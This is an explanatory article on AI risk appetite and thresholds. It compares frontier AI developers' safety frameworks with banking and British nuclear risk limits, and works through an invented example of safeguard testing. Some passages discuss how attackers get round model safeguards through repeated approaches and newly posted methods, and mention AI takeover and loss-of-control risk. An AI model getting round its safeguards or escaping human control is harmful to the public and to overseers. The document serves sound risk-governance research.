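# Corporate disclosure of risk appetite for AI, and whether publishing risk assessments changes what firms do

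## What is risk appetite, and how does it differ from a risk assessment?

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. The term belongs to corporate risk management and is most familiar in banking, where supervisors have pressed firms since the 2008 financial crisis to write their appetite down. A risk assessment is the process of identifying a risk and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The directors of a chemical company might learn from an assessment that one of their plants has a 1-in-5,000 chance of exploding next year. Whether they should run the plant at that level of risk depends on how much risk they are willing to take, which a more careful estimate won't settle.

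Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, assess those models for catastrophic risk (the risk of very severe harm, such as mass deaths or loss of control over an AI system) and publish much of what they find. They seldom say how much of that risk they would accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that some companies had set thresholds for what their models could do, but apparently no clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) described much the same practice.

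### The basic terms

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" in the vocabulary that accompanies ISO 31000, its risk management guidelines. India adopted that vocabulary word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). The definition is very broad, because the effect can be good or bad and the objectives are the organisation's own. A company that did not count public health among its objectives could treat a poisoned river as a risk only insofar as it led to fines. Safety engineers use a narrower definition, the probability and severity of harm to people, which Ziosi and colleagues prefer for frontier AI because the aim is to protect human life.

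Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. ISO notes that it can include risks nobody has identified, so a company's published figure for it may be incomplete.

ISO defines risk appetite as the risk an organisation is "willing to pursue or retain". Risk tolerance is the readiness to bear residual risk to achieve an objective. In practice, people often use "tolerance" to mean a limit on a particular risk that the organisation says it will not exceed. The most useful limits combine a probability with a severity, for example "no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people". Such a limit is one kind of risk acceptance criterion, a condition under which an organisation will accept a risk. Koessler and colleagues mention other criteria, such as the use of the best available technology and the consent of the people affected, neither of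 which requires a number.

Banking has a more developed set of terms. In 2011, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, noted that measurable, actionable risk appetite frameworks were still uncommon. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) defines risk capacity as the most risk a bank can take before it breaches its capital and liquidity requirements or its obligations to depositors and others. Risk appetite is the level and types of risk the bank is willing to take within that capacity. Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines and categories of risk, and the risk profile is the bank's actual exposure at a point in time.

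Suppose a bank could lose £10 billion before falling below its required capital (its capacity). Its directors are willing to lose £4 billion in a severe recession (its appetite), and they allot £1.5 billion of this to property lending (a limit). The risk department calculates that the bank's current loans would lose £3 billion in such a recession (its profile), so the bank is within its appetite. The Board expects the directors to approve a written statement of all this, with numbers where possible and plain descriptions for risks that are hard to measure, such as damage to the bank's reputation. The Board avoids the word "tolerance" because different authors mean slightly different things by it.

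### Estimating, limiting, deciding, publishing

People often say a company is "managing" its risks without distinguishing four acts: estimating a risk, setting a limit on it, deciding whether to proceed, and publishing any of these. ISO has a separate term for each (roughly, risk analysis, risk criteria, risk acceptance and risk reporting), and a company can do any one of the four without the others.

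Suppose an AI developer has a new model that is unusually good at biology. Its safety team circulates a memo estimating that release would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The company hasn't decided what figure would be too high, so it doesn't act on the estimate. A second company's board resolves never to add more than 1 in 100,000, but no team estimates the risk to compare with that limit. A third company has neither an estimate nor a limit, and its chief executive releases the model because a competitor released one last week. A fourth publishes forty pages on how it tests for biological risk, but they contain no estimate, limit or decision.

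The third company still has a risk appetite because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, developers that make decisions of this kind necessarily accept some level of risk. But it has no limit against which its own board, or anyone else, could check the decision.

ISO defines risk assessment as identifying, analysing and evaluating risk. Many assessments leave out the last step, which is to compare the results of the analysis with criteria to see whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable. A company without criteria can't do this. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), an agreement among government bodies that study AI safety, suggests setting such criteria by defining risk tolerance in advance, so that a given level of risk leads to a given set of safeguards.

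### A stated limit: the British nuclear bands

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has stated limits of this kind for both old and new nuclear plants. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (ONR, 2024) divides risks into three bands. ONR would allow an unacceptable risk only in exceptional circumstances. A tolerable risk is one that people are willing to live with in return for some benefit, provided the operator controls it properly and keeps looking for ways to reduce it. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that inspectors normally won't spend effort on reducing it further. Most nuclear activity in Britain falls in the tolerable band, and ONR adds that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable".

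ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) puts numbers on the boundaries. All of them are yearly.

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, from all activities on the site | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a member of the public, from all activities on the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of any one person, on or off the site, from radiation accidents at the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
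| Accidents at the site that kill 100 or more people, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

In their work on AI, Koessler and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues both give the 1-in-10,000 limit as "per plant-year", but ONR sets it for one person's risk from everything on the site. If the limit applied to each plant separately, someone living beside a site with five plants could face five times the risk that ONR calls unacceptable. ONR has separate limits for single facilities, and it calculates that a facility that only just met them would expose a person off the site to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the site limit.

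Most of the boundaries are ONR policy; only certain limits on radiation dose are law. The legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. That duty applies in all three bands, including the lowest.

A plant also doesn't close automatically when its risk crosses the upper boundary. ONR will consider shutting it, but will let it run if the operator can show that there is no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk in the short term and has a plan to cut it later. Some stores of hazardous material can't be switched off. So even in an industry with published numerical limits, setting a limit is separate from deciding whether to proceed. ONR also tells its inspectors not to get drawn into arguments over small recalculations that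 bring an estimate just under a target, since lowering the number this way "does not make an unsafe situation safe".

ONR is revising these rules. Its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), keeps every boundary in the table but renames the lower one the "regulatory focus level". According to ONR (2026), the new name is meant to clarify that the figure guides inspectors' attention and is not a target for operators, who can choose their own metrics. The draft also loosens several lower boundaries for radiation dose. ONR planned to publish the final text by the end of 2026, and intends to update the risk framework after a government panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk has reported.

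### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

AI developers and regulators set limits too, though mostly not in terms of harm. Koessler and colleagues sort these thresholds by what they measure.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to identify models that may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This measure is attractive because a developer can work it out before training starts. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model will be, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer scrutiny.

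A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A developer might decide not to release a model without extra safeguards once it can talk a novice through making a biological weapon. This kind of threshold is closer to the harm, and testers can measure capabilities, though imperfectly. It does not account for how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, or how well prepared everyone else is. Two models with identical capabilities carry very different risks if one has strict access controls and anyone can download the other.

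A risk threshold states the harm itself, as the ONR limits do. One example from Koessler and colleagues is that the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. This is the quantity people actually care about, and it is also by far the hardest to estimate. (The labels are not always reliable. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the phrase "risk thresholds" for what were really capability thresholds.)

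These estimates also need a baseline. Developers increasingly report marginal risk, which is the risk their own model adds to what already exists. Suppose existing models have raised the yearly chance of some attack from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and a new model would raise it to 3.2 in 1,000. The new model's marginal risk is only 0.2 in 1,000, but if ten developers in a row each added that much, the total would reach 5 in 1,000 without anyone reporting a large number. Ziosi and colleagues raise this worry, and add that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and a competitor's model.

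### Where companies disclose AI risk

Developers spread their disclosures across several documents. A safety framework is a standing policy on how the developer will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its models, and it is the most fitting place to state a limit. A system card accompanies a new model and reports the tests and safeguards for that model. In a periodic risk report, the developer judges the overall risk from its models and explains why it has decided to proceed. Sometimes an outside body that has seen non-public material also publishes an external review, giving its own judgement of the company's assessment.

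Securities filings are written for investors, so their "risk factors" section lists what could hurt shareholders, such as lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of customers. A catastrophe that killed thousands of members of the public would belong there because it might lower the share price.

### Who bears the risk

The comparison with banking fails on that last point. The Financial Stability Board expects a bank to express its risk appetite largely in terms of its own earnings, capital and liquidity, because the bank is the first to bear the losses. But losses can fall on others too. The Board wrote its principles as part of an effort to reduce moral hazard at very large banks, which is the temptation to gamble when someone else will cover the loss.

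An AI developer is different because the people who would die in an attack planned with its model's help are mostly not its shareholders, staff or customers, and the company can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and its models have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. Even if the disaster wiped out the company, its owners' expected loss would be $50 million a year, which they might reasonably accept as a cost of doing business. The expected loss to everyone else would be 100 lives a year. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

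Risk capacity is not much help here either, since a company's balance sheet has no bearing on how many deaths among strangers would be too many. The nuclear limits are a closer model because ONR, a public body, sets them and judges the risk from accidents by the harm they would do to the people most exposed, including those living closest to the site.

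## Should AI companies say publicly how much risk they accept?

Most people who might die in a disaster involving an AI model have no say in whether a company releases it, and they usually can't find out how large a risk the company considered acceptable. Some researchers want developers to publish that figure. Developers have generally preferred to publish limits on what their models can do instead, and some of their reasons are good.

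### The case for a public limit

A company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, even if it has set no limit. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, describe a conversation they often encounter about ASL-3, one of the safety levels in Anthropic's framework. One person thinks a model at this level is too dangerous even with the safeguards Anthropic requires, and points to an attack that could kill more than a million people. The other thinks the safeguards reduce the chance of that attack to about 5%. When the first asks whether 5% is acceptable, the second says yes, because nobody could get it much lower and holding back would be at least as risky.

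A 5% chance of a million deaths is 50,000 deaths in expectation. Further tests of the model won't settle whether that is too many, since two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. SaferAI's researchers conclude that a company picks a risk tolerance, knowingly or not, whenever it declares some safeguards good enough for some capability.

If a company keeps its risk tolerance to itself, outsiders have trouble arguing with it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in the SaferAI study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, give this as one of two reasons for making tolerances explicit. Suppose a company promises to add a certain filter once its model can help a novice make a pathogen, and a biosecurity expert thinks the filter is too weak. The company might disagree with her about how well the filter works, or it might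 agree and accept the remaining risk. She would need a different argument in each case, and she can't tell which one to make.

Companies are also harder to compare. Ziosi and colleagues observe that Meta used its capability thresholds as tripwires for halting a release or stopping development, while Anthropic and OpenAI used theirs to trigger successive sets of safeguards. This makes it hard for regulators, users and other developers to understand each company's choices. The probability of a given amount of harm would be a common unit. SaferAI's researchers would also use it to compare AI with the risks that other industries impose on society, and to weigh AI's risks against its benefits.

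SaferAI's researchers also make a moral case for disclosure, treating it as a matter of public accountability. People who debate AI risk on internet forums have put the point more sharply, arguing that a gamble with everyone's lives might conceivably be justified, but not if a company takes it unilaterally and won't tell anyone how big it is. Knowing about a risk is not the same as consenting to it, because nobody can opt out of a risk like an engineered pandemic. But people can press their governments to act, so the value of the information depends a good deal on whether governments are able to.

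Stelling and colleagues' second reason is that an explicit tolerance lets people see when a company weakens its standards. Written promises without numbers already have this effect. An early version of Anthropic's safety framework said the company would manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer noticed that a later version dropped this promise, which they could do only because Anthropic had written it down. An unwritten tolerance could drift from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 over several releases, and no one, not even the company's own staff, would be able to say when it changed.

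A numerical limit would also make changes in a company's commitments easier to interpret. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clear justification, so readers couldn't tell a sensible response to new evidence from a lowering of standards. If a company published both a risk estimate and a limit, readers could see whether it had lowered the estimate because it thinks it has learned something about the risk, or raised the limit because it has become willing to take more.

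### The MIRI critique

Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote their critique for a series run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published between December 2023 and March 2025. In these frameworks, no company stated how much residual risk it considered acceptable or gave a plan for estimating it.

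Collman and colleagues object partly because the frameworks describe only specific threats, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and what the company will do about each. They think companies should estimate total risk, including the chance that a company has overlooked a threat, that a test misses a dangerous capability, or that a safeguard fails. Anthropic's framework, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company didn't yet understand that capability well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that "the risk from this is below X%" would be a valid reason to leave something out, but that a lack of understanding is not.

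Under one proposal, each developer would publish its estimate of total risk, how reliable it thinks its safeguards are, how it trades off false alarms against missed dangers in testing, and how much residual risk from its own work it will accept. It would also explain how it arrived at each figure. The company should then either stop or explain why continuing is worth the risk.

Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, and they expect honest figures to show that continuing is reckless. But one can accept their request without sharing that expectation, since a developer that thought its risks were tiny could use the same figures to show it.

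### Beliefs about AI risk and limits on one's own

Company leaders talk about extreme risks in public. *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's effort to grade AI companies on safety, collects examples. Anthropic's chief executive, its president and two other co-founders signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". These statements express beliefs about AI in general, so a reader can't infer from them what either company would refuse to do.

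A writer on an internet forum proposed that each lab publish a page on its website giving its leaders' own estimates of the risk from AI. In the writer's made-up example, a lab's leaders put the risk of AI killing over a billion people at around 10%, and the chance of an AI from their own lab doing so in the next five years at around 3%. The writer also wanted labs to define words like "catastrophe", and would have been satisfied even with very optimistic estimates, because critics could then point to a clear disagreement.

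Neither number in that example is a limit. The 10% is a belief about the world and the 3% is a forecast about one company, so the lab could publish both and carry on even if its forecast rose to 6% or 20%. A limit would be a statement such as "we will stop if our estimate for our own models goes above 1%". The forum post that prompted the proposal came closer to a call for limits. Under it, labs would admit they are building something dangerous, give the specific circumstances they think justify it, and name the observations that would make them consider stopping.

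A chief executive might think there is a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe and still hold the company to a very strict limit on its own contribution, because most of the danger comes from competitors. The executive might also argue that the company makes the world safer by developing AI. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the company's own models cause a catastrophe, and the total risk from all developers is 10%. If the company shut down, less careful rivals might take its place and push the total up to 11%. In that case, the company's models account for 3 percentage points of risk, but the total is 1 point lower than it would be if the company shut down.

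Any published limit would have to specify which of these it covers. The second measure makes the company look better and depends on a guess about what its rivals would do, which outsiders can hardly check. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic's founders partly justified starting the company by what its research would teach the world about AI risk, but they knew of no quantified case published by Anthropic that its work reduces risk on balance.

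### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it represents many of the companies that would have to disclose how much risk they accept. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society, but says they are too hard to implement for now. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little history to go on, their models may fail in new ways, and the harm depends on how people and institutions respond.

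The Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds because developers can measure capabilities more easily than risks, though capability thresholds can fail to account for how people will actually use a system. The Forum's other reason is that setting a risk threshold requires a discussion about which harms are worth which benefits, and it thinks that discussion should involve more than the developers.

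The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that the main threats in frontier AI are often deliberate. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from past failures, but a terrorist group can change its plan after a developer blocks the first one. When developers produce numbers, they often get them by asking experts.

Numbers based on such weak evidence may look more precise than they are. Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can create this false precision and hide uncertainty, especially when people use them to compare very different kinds of risk. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a 2025 podcast that people who haven't studied forecasting are bad at estimating any probability below 10%. The best he could do for an extremely bad outcome from AI, he said, was "somewhere between 0 and 10%". By comparison,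 Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 unacceptable for an accident that kills 100 people. Mann wasn't giving a yearly figure, but a 10% risk spread over fifty years would still be about 200 times the nuclear limit each year, for an outcome that could be far worse.

Collman and colleagues argue that even a guess is worth publishing if the company says how uncertain it is and updates it. They write that if critics then say the numbers are wrong, "that is, to some extent, the whole point". They cite NASA as frequently publishing both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. SaferAI's researchers point to nuclear power, where the first probability estimates were poor, but producing them pushed experts to publish their methods. Outsiders criticised those methods and the industry improved them. SaferAI's researchers suspect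 that some AI developers already make such estimates internally but don't publish them because "numbers seem unserious".

The nuclear precedent is encouraging but only partly fits. Nuclear engineers could use the failure rates of pumps and valves to correct their estimates, but AI developers have much less to check theirs against. Criticism might take many years to improve an estimate of the chance that AI helps to start a pandemic.

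Still, the objection applies much more to estimates than to limits. A limit such as "No more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people" describes what a company is willing to do, and setting it requires no historical data. A company could publish that limit while admitting that it doesn't know whether it complies. The admission would be embarrassing but informative, because readers would learn that the company's tests can't yet support the assurance they might have assumed. The Forum is still right that a company also needs something it can measure soon, and capability thresholds can serve that purpose with or without a stated limit.

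### Customers, lawsuits and going first

One participant in the forum discussion objected that a company would lose business by being candid about risk. If OpenAI announced a 10% chance that its technology would kill a billion people while Meta kept dismissing such talk as fearmongering, business customers would prefer Meta, and regulators might target OpenAI first. Another participant replied that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly put the chance of AI ending human civilisation at around 25% without any obvious loss of business.

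That is some evidence that customers tolerate alarming beliefs. It is weaker evidence that they would tolerate a published risk limit, because Amodei was talking about the technology as a whole, while a company that says "we accept a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that our own model contributes to mass deaths" is talking about the product it is trying to sell.

A company that states how much risk it accepts also creates evidence that a plaintiff's lawyer could use after a disaster. A stated limit would show that the company had knowingly accepted the risk, which its published risk assessments alone might not, and it is hard to predict how a jury would react to that. The company could argue that the assessments already show it foresaw the danger, so silence about the limit wouldn't protect it much, and that a record of staying within a reasonable limit might even help its defence. California's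 SB-53 creates a similar problem. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A precise limit gives the state something to enforce, so a developer's lawyers may well prefer phrases like "as appropriate".

All these disadvantages are greatest for the company that publishes first. The forum participants suggested that labs could publish at the same time, though they worried that agreeing to do so might break competition law. A government could avoid that problem by requiring everyone to publish. A company could also state in advance that it may change its limit if competitors behave worse. The Forum describes such a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable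 protections. OpenAI had to confirm that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Such clauses reduce the disadvantage of publishing first but, as Stelling and colleagues complain, they also tie the standard to industry practice rather than to an absolute level of risk.

Companies could instead disclose their limits privately. Collman and colleagues would accept closed sessions as a minimum, provided the auditors and regulators attending could spot inadequate plans and had the power to halt dangerous work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly follows this approach, since companies that sign it send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), these companies will set "clear and measurable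 thresholds" for acceptable risk and explain how the thresholds guide their decisions. Private disclosure would spare a company most of the trouble with customers, but the public would have to trust the regulator to object on its behalf.

### Could a published limit make the risk look normal?

If a company publishes an acceptable level of risk, such as 1 in 10,000, its staff may come to treat anything below that as safe, and competitors can cite the figure to justify accepting the same risk. This worry has some support from nuclear safety, where Britain's regulator has proposed renaming one of its risk boundaries to make clear that it isn't a target for operators. The Frontier Model Forum raises a related worry about what it calls "risk creep", in which small marginal risks build up from one developer to the next.

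OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the company to keep developing models that it still rated as "high" risk after safeguards. The definition of "high" included enabling anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Collman and colleagues regard this as a statement of acceptable risk, though it gives no numbers. They say the level is far too high, but that publishing it is "better than silence".

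In that case publication gave critics something to attack, which is roughly what its advocates hope for, but critics may not always win. If nobody with influence objects to a bad limit, it could well become the industry standard. A company can reduce this danger by stating, as British nuclear law does, that it must keep lowering the risk wherever reasonably practicable, even below the limit.

### Who has the right to set the limit?

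Even if a company publishes a careful and moderate limit, a critic can ask what right it has to decide how many strangers it may put at risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to meet it. The figure is one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely.

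Norway's petroleum regulations require each offshore operator to set its own criteria for acceptable risk of major accidents and environmental damage, on the principle that whoever runs the operation should identify and control its hazards. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) examined this arrangement using expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty, and concluded that criteria set by the industry would not in general serve society as a whole.

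An honest company that set its risk limit by looking at its own losses would set it too high, as the earlier example of a $500 billion developer shows. Its owners stood to lose $50 million a year in expectation, while everyone else stood to lose 100 lives. Suppose a new safeguard would halve the risk for $200 million a year. The owners would turn it down because it would save them only $25 million a year. But it would also save 50 lives a year in expectation, worth $500 million if we value a life at $10 million, so society would want the company to buy it.

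Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* notes that similar reasoning has led governments to stop food and drug manufacturers from being the sole judges of their own products' safety. It also cites a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best measures for reducing systemic risk, but commented that they might work only if legitimate third parties set them. The Frontier Model Forum partly agrees. It says that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires public discussion and suitable governance structures, and that developers can contribute by being transparent about their thresholds and how they make decisions.

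An essay posted on an internet forum in 2026 proposed global rules against building any system with more than a 1-in-a-million chance of taking over or causing extinction, arguing that all of humanity should have a say. With about 8 billion people alive, even that limit would permit up to 8,000 expected deaths per system from extinction alone. There is no obvious reason to let whichever company is ahead decide how much risk to accept.

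This is a good argument against giving companies the final say on acceptable risk, but it does little to justify letting them keep their own limits private. A company has no right to set a limit for society, but it already applies one each time it releases a model. Publishing that limit wouldn't make it legitimate or binding on anyone else, but it would help a regulator. SaferAI's researchers argue that a regulator could impose a risk tolerance more easily than a list of capability thresholds and safeguards, which would soon become outdated as the technology changes. The regulator could start by learning how much risk each company accepts now.

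No company can set the total risk from all AI developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025) notes that discussion tends to focus on individual companies, while society is accepting the risk from all of them together. If ten developers each kept to a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, the combined yearly chance would be about 1 in 10,000, assuming the risks were independent. If a government thought that was too high, it would have to decide how to divide a smaller total among the ten, and whether to reserve a share for new developers.

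## How would a stated limit on risk be turned into decisions?

Suppose a government or company sets a limit, such as no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The staff who decide whether to release a model can't test directly whether it meets that limit, because no experiment on a model can measure the yearly chance of such an attack. They have to work back from the limit to things they can measure, such as what the model can do and how often its safeguards fail.

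In most industries that have risk thresholds, companies apply them directly. Before a major decision, a company estimates the risk and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, it adds safety measures and estimates again. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for this to be the main method. They recommend that a company use its risk threshold to set a capability threshold, which is the level of capability at which an AI system's risk would exceed the risk threshold, and make most of its decisions by testing the system against that level. To set the capability threshold, the company builds a risk model, which maps the steps by which the system could lead to harm. It uses the model to estimate roughly where the capability threshold should be and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds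 in a similar way, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

A risk threshold is useful even if nobody compares an estimate with it at release. A company that has just paid for a large training run has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues expect a threshold set in advance to make such motivated reasoning harder. A threshold also avoids committing the company too early to specific safeguards that may turn out to be the wrong ones. But it gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

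*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter procedure. The company first sets a risk tolerance. If it can't put a number on the severity of a harm, it can describe an event and set the highest probability it will accept, such as a 10% yearly chance that someone damages critical infrastructure with the help of a language model. It then uses risk modelling to turn the tolerance into pairs of measurements. In each pair, the key risk indicator is a proxy for danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking exercises. The key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get round them.

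Each pair of capability and safeguard levels works as an if-then rule. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, if a model reaches 60% on a hacking benchmark called Cybench, the company must protect it against theft to a specified level, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The company's risk tolerance and the model's capability together determine the minimum safeguards. If the company can't meet that minimum, it must pause development until it can.

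The two proposals differ mainly in how much weight they give the number. Koessler and colleagues want companies to weigh other considerations when setting capability thresholds, so a company could set one higher than its risk model implies if it thought the benefits were large enough. Campos and colleagues leave much less room for that. But in a footnote to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, they acknowledge that quantifying the link between capabilities and risks is difficult with current methods. Their rule could therefore halt a project, or let it proceed, based on a number that is hard to defend.

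Campos and colleagues also describe the tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among different capabilities. A company that wants to build an excellent coding model might allot more of its budget to cyberattack risk and less to biological risk. This requires comparing different kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts estimated the severity of harms ranging from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and it raises the question of how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression. A budget that covers only one kind of catastrophe avoids this problem.

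### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Society tolerates a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that AI models bring about an attack that kills more than 100,000 people and would not otherwise have happened. Five developers make models capable enough to add to this risk, and experts have identified four pathways to such an attack, one of which is a terrorist remaking a known virus in a laboratory. The regulator splits the total evenly into twenty shares, so each developer may add a risk of 1 in 200,000 per year on each pathway.

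For the virus pathway, suppose two groups a year make a serious attempt using one developer's model. Under the limit, the model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 1 in 400,000. Experts judge from the model's test results that, without any safeguards, it would raise the chance by 1 in 1,000. The safeguards therefore have to keep all but 1 in 400 attempts from benefiting from the model, since 1 in 400 of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 400,000.

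Campos and colleagues would call the test results the key risk indicator and the safeguards' failure rate the key control indicator, which has a threshold of 1 in 400.

To show that it meets the threshold, the developer hires people to attack the safeguards. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 400, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be (399/400)^n, which drops below 5% at about 1,200 trials. So 1,200 trials without a failure would let the developer say with 95% confidence that it is within the limit. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 1,900. If the other three pathways had the same requirements and needed separate tests, the developer would need about 4,800 trials without a failure.

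If the model can't pass, the developer could improve its safeguards, hold it back, or restrict who gets access, which would reduce the number of attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for access by multiplying the harm from a model by a factor that depends on how the developer releases it. The factor is 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for one that only approved users can reach, and possibly higher for one that anyone can download. People who download a model can remove its safeguards. In the example, a developer that wanted to publish its model for download could therefore hardly count on safeguards, and the model itself would have to add no more than 1 in 400,000 per attempt.

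### What happens when the inputs are wrong

The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well. The table shows how the result changes when one invented figure changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change to the example | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 400 | 1,200 |
| 20 serious attempts a year instead of 2 | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 |
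| Unprotected model adds 1 in 100 per attempt | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Unprotected model adds 1 in 10,000 per attempt | 1 in 40 | 120 |
| Regulator reserves half the total for pathways nobody has modelled | 1 in 800 | 2,400 |

The number of attempts is especially hard to find out. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found little data on how many cybercriminals there are or how often they try, even though cybercrime is common. Criminals don't publish this information, and victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations. For biological attacks, researchers mostly have to guess. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Righetti (2025) assumes that among science and engineering graduates able to make a dangerous virus, about 0.03 in a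 million would try in a given year. In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI doubles that rate and also increases the number of graduates able to make such a virus. A developer that treated the number of attempts as fixed would miss part of its model's effect.

Attackers also adapt, so the 1,200 trials are less reassuring than they sound. The calculation assumes independent trials, but 1,200 rewordings of one trick are closer to a single trial. Each trial also has to represent a whole attempt, because a patient attacker will try many approaches. If a safeguard fails 1 time in 400 against any one approach, someone who tries 50 unrelated approaches has about a 12% chance of getting through, nearly fifty times the rate the example allows. A realistic trial would be a full campaign by skilled people, and 1,200 of those would be very expensive.

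Even then, the result would describe only the attacks known at the time. Once someone posts a new method online, the failure rate could rise from nearly zero to nearly one for everyone who reads the post. Campos and colleagues want developers to keep monitoring both indicators after release, which should reveal the change, though possibly too late. Murray, Quarks and colleagues left safeguards out of their cyber estimates, arguing that determined attackers could still get round those on the most advanced models.

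There may also be a fifth pathway. The same researchers say that completely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach, because their method starts from attacks that experts can already describe. A regulator could reserve part of the budget for unknown pathways, as in the last row of the table, but it couldn't check whether half was enough. The four known pathways also aren't fully separate, since one method of getting round a developer's safeguards might open all of them at once.

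The 1-in-1,000 figure for the unprotected model is also a matter of judgement. A developer can measure whether its model answers virology questions correctly, but it needs experts to estimate how this affects a terrorist's chance of success. Uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without an AI model's help, offer a rare chance to check the experts' estimates. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers use so many of these studies in this area because reliable estimates are scarce, and says they are most common for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

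### How well experts predict, and how much they disagree

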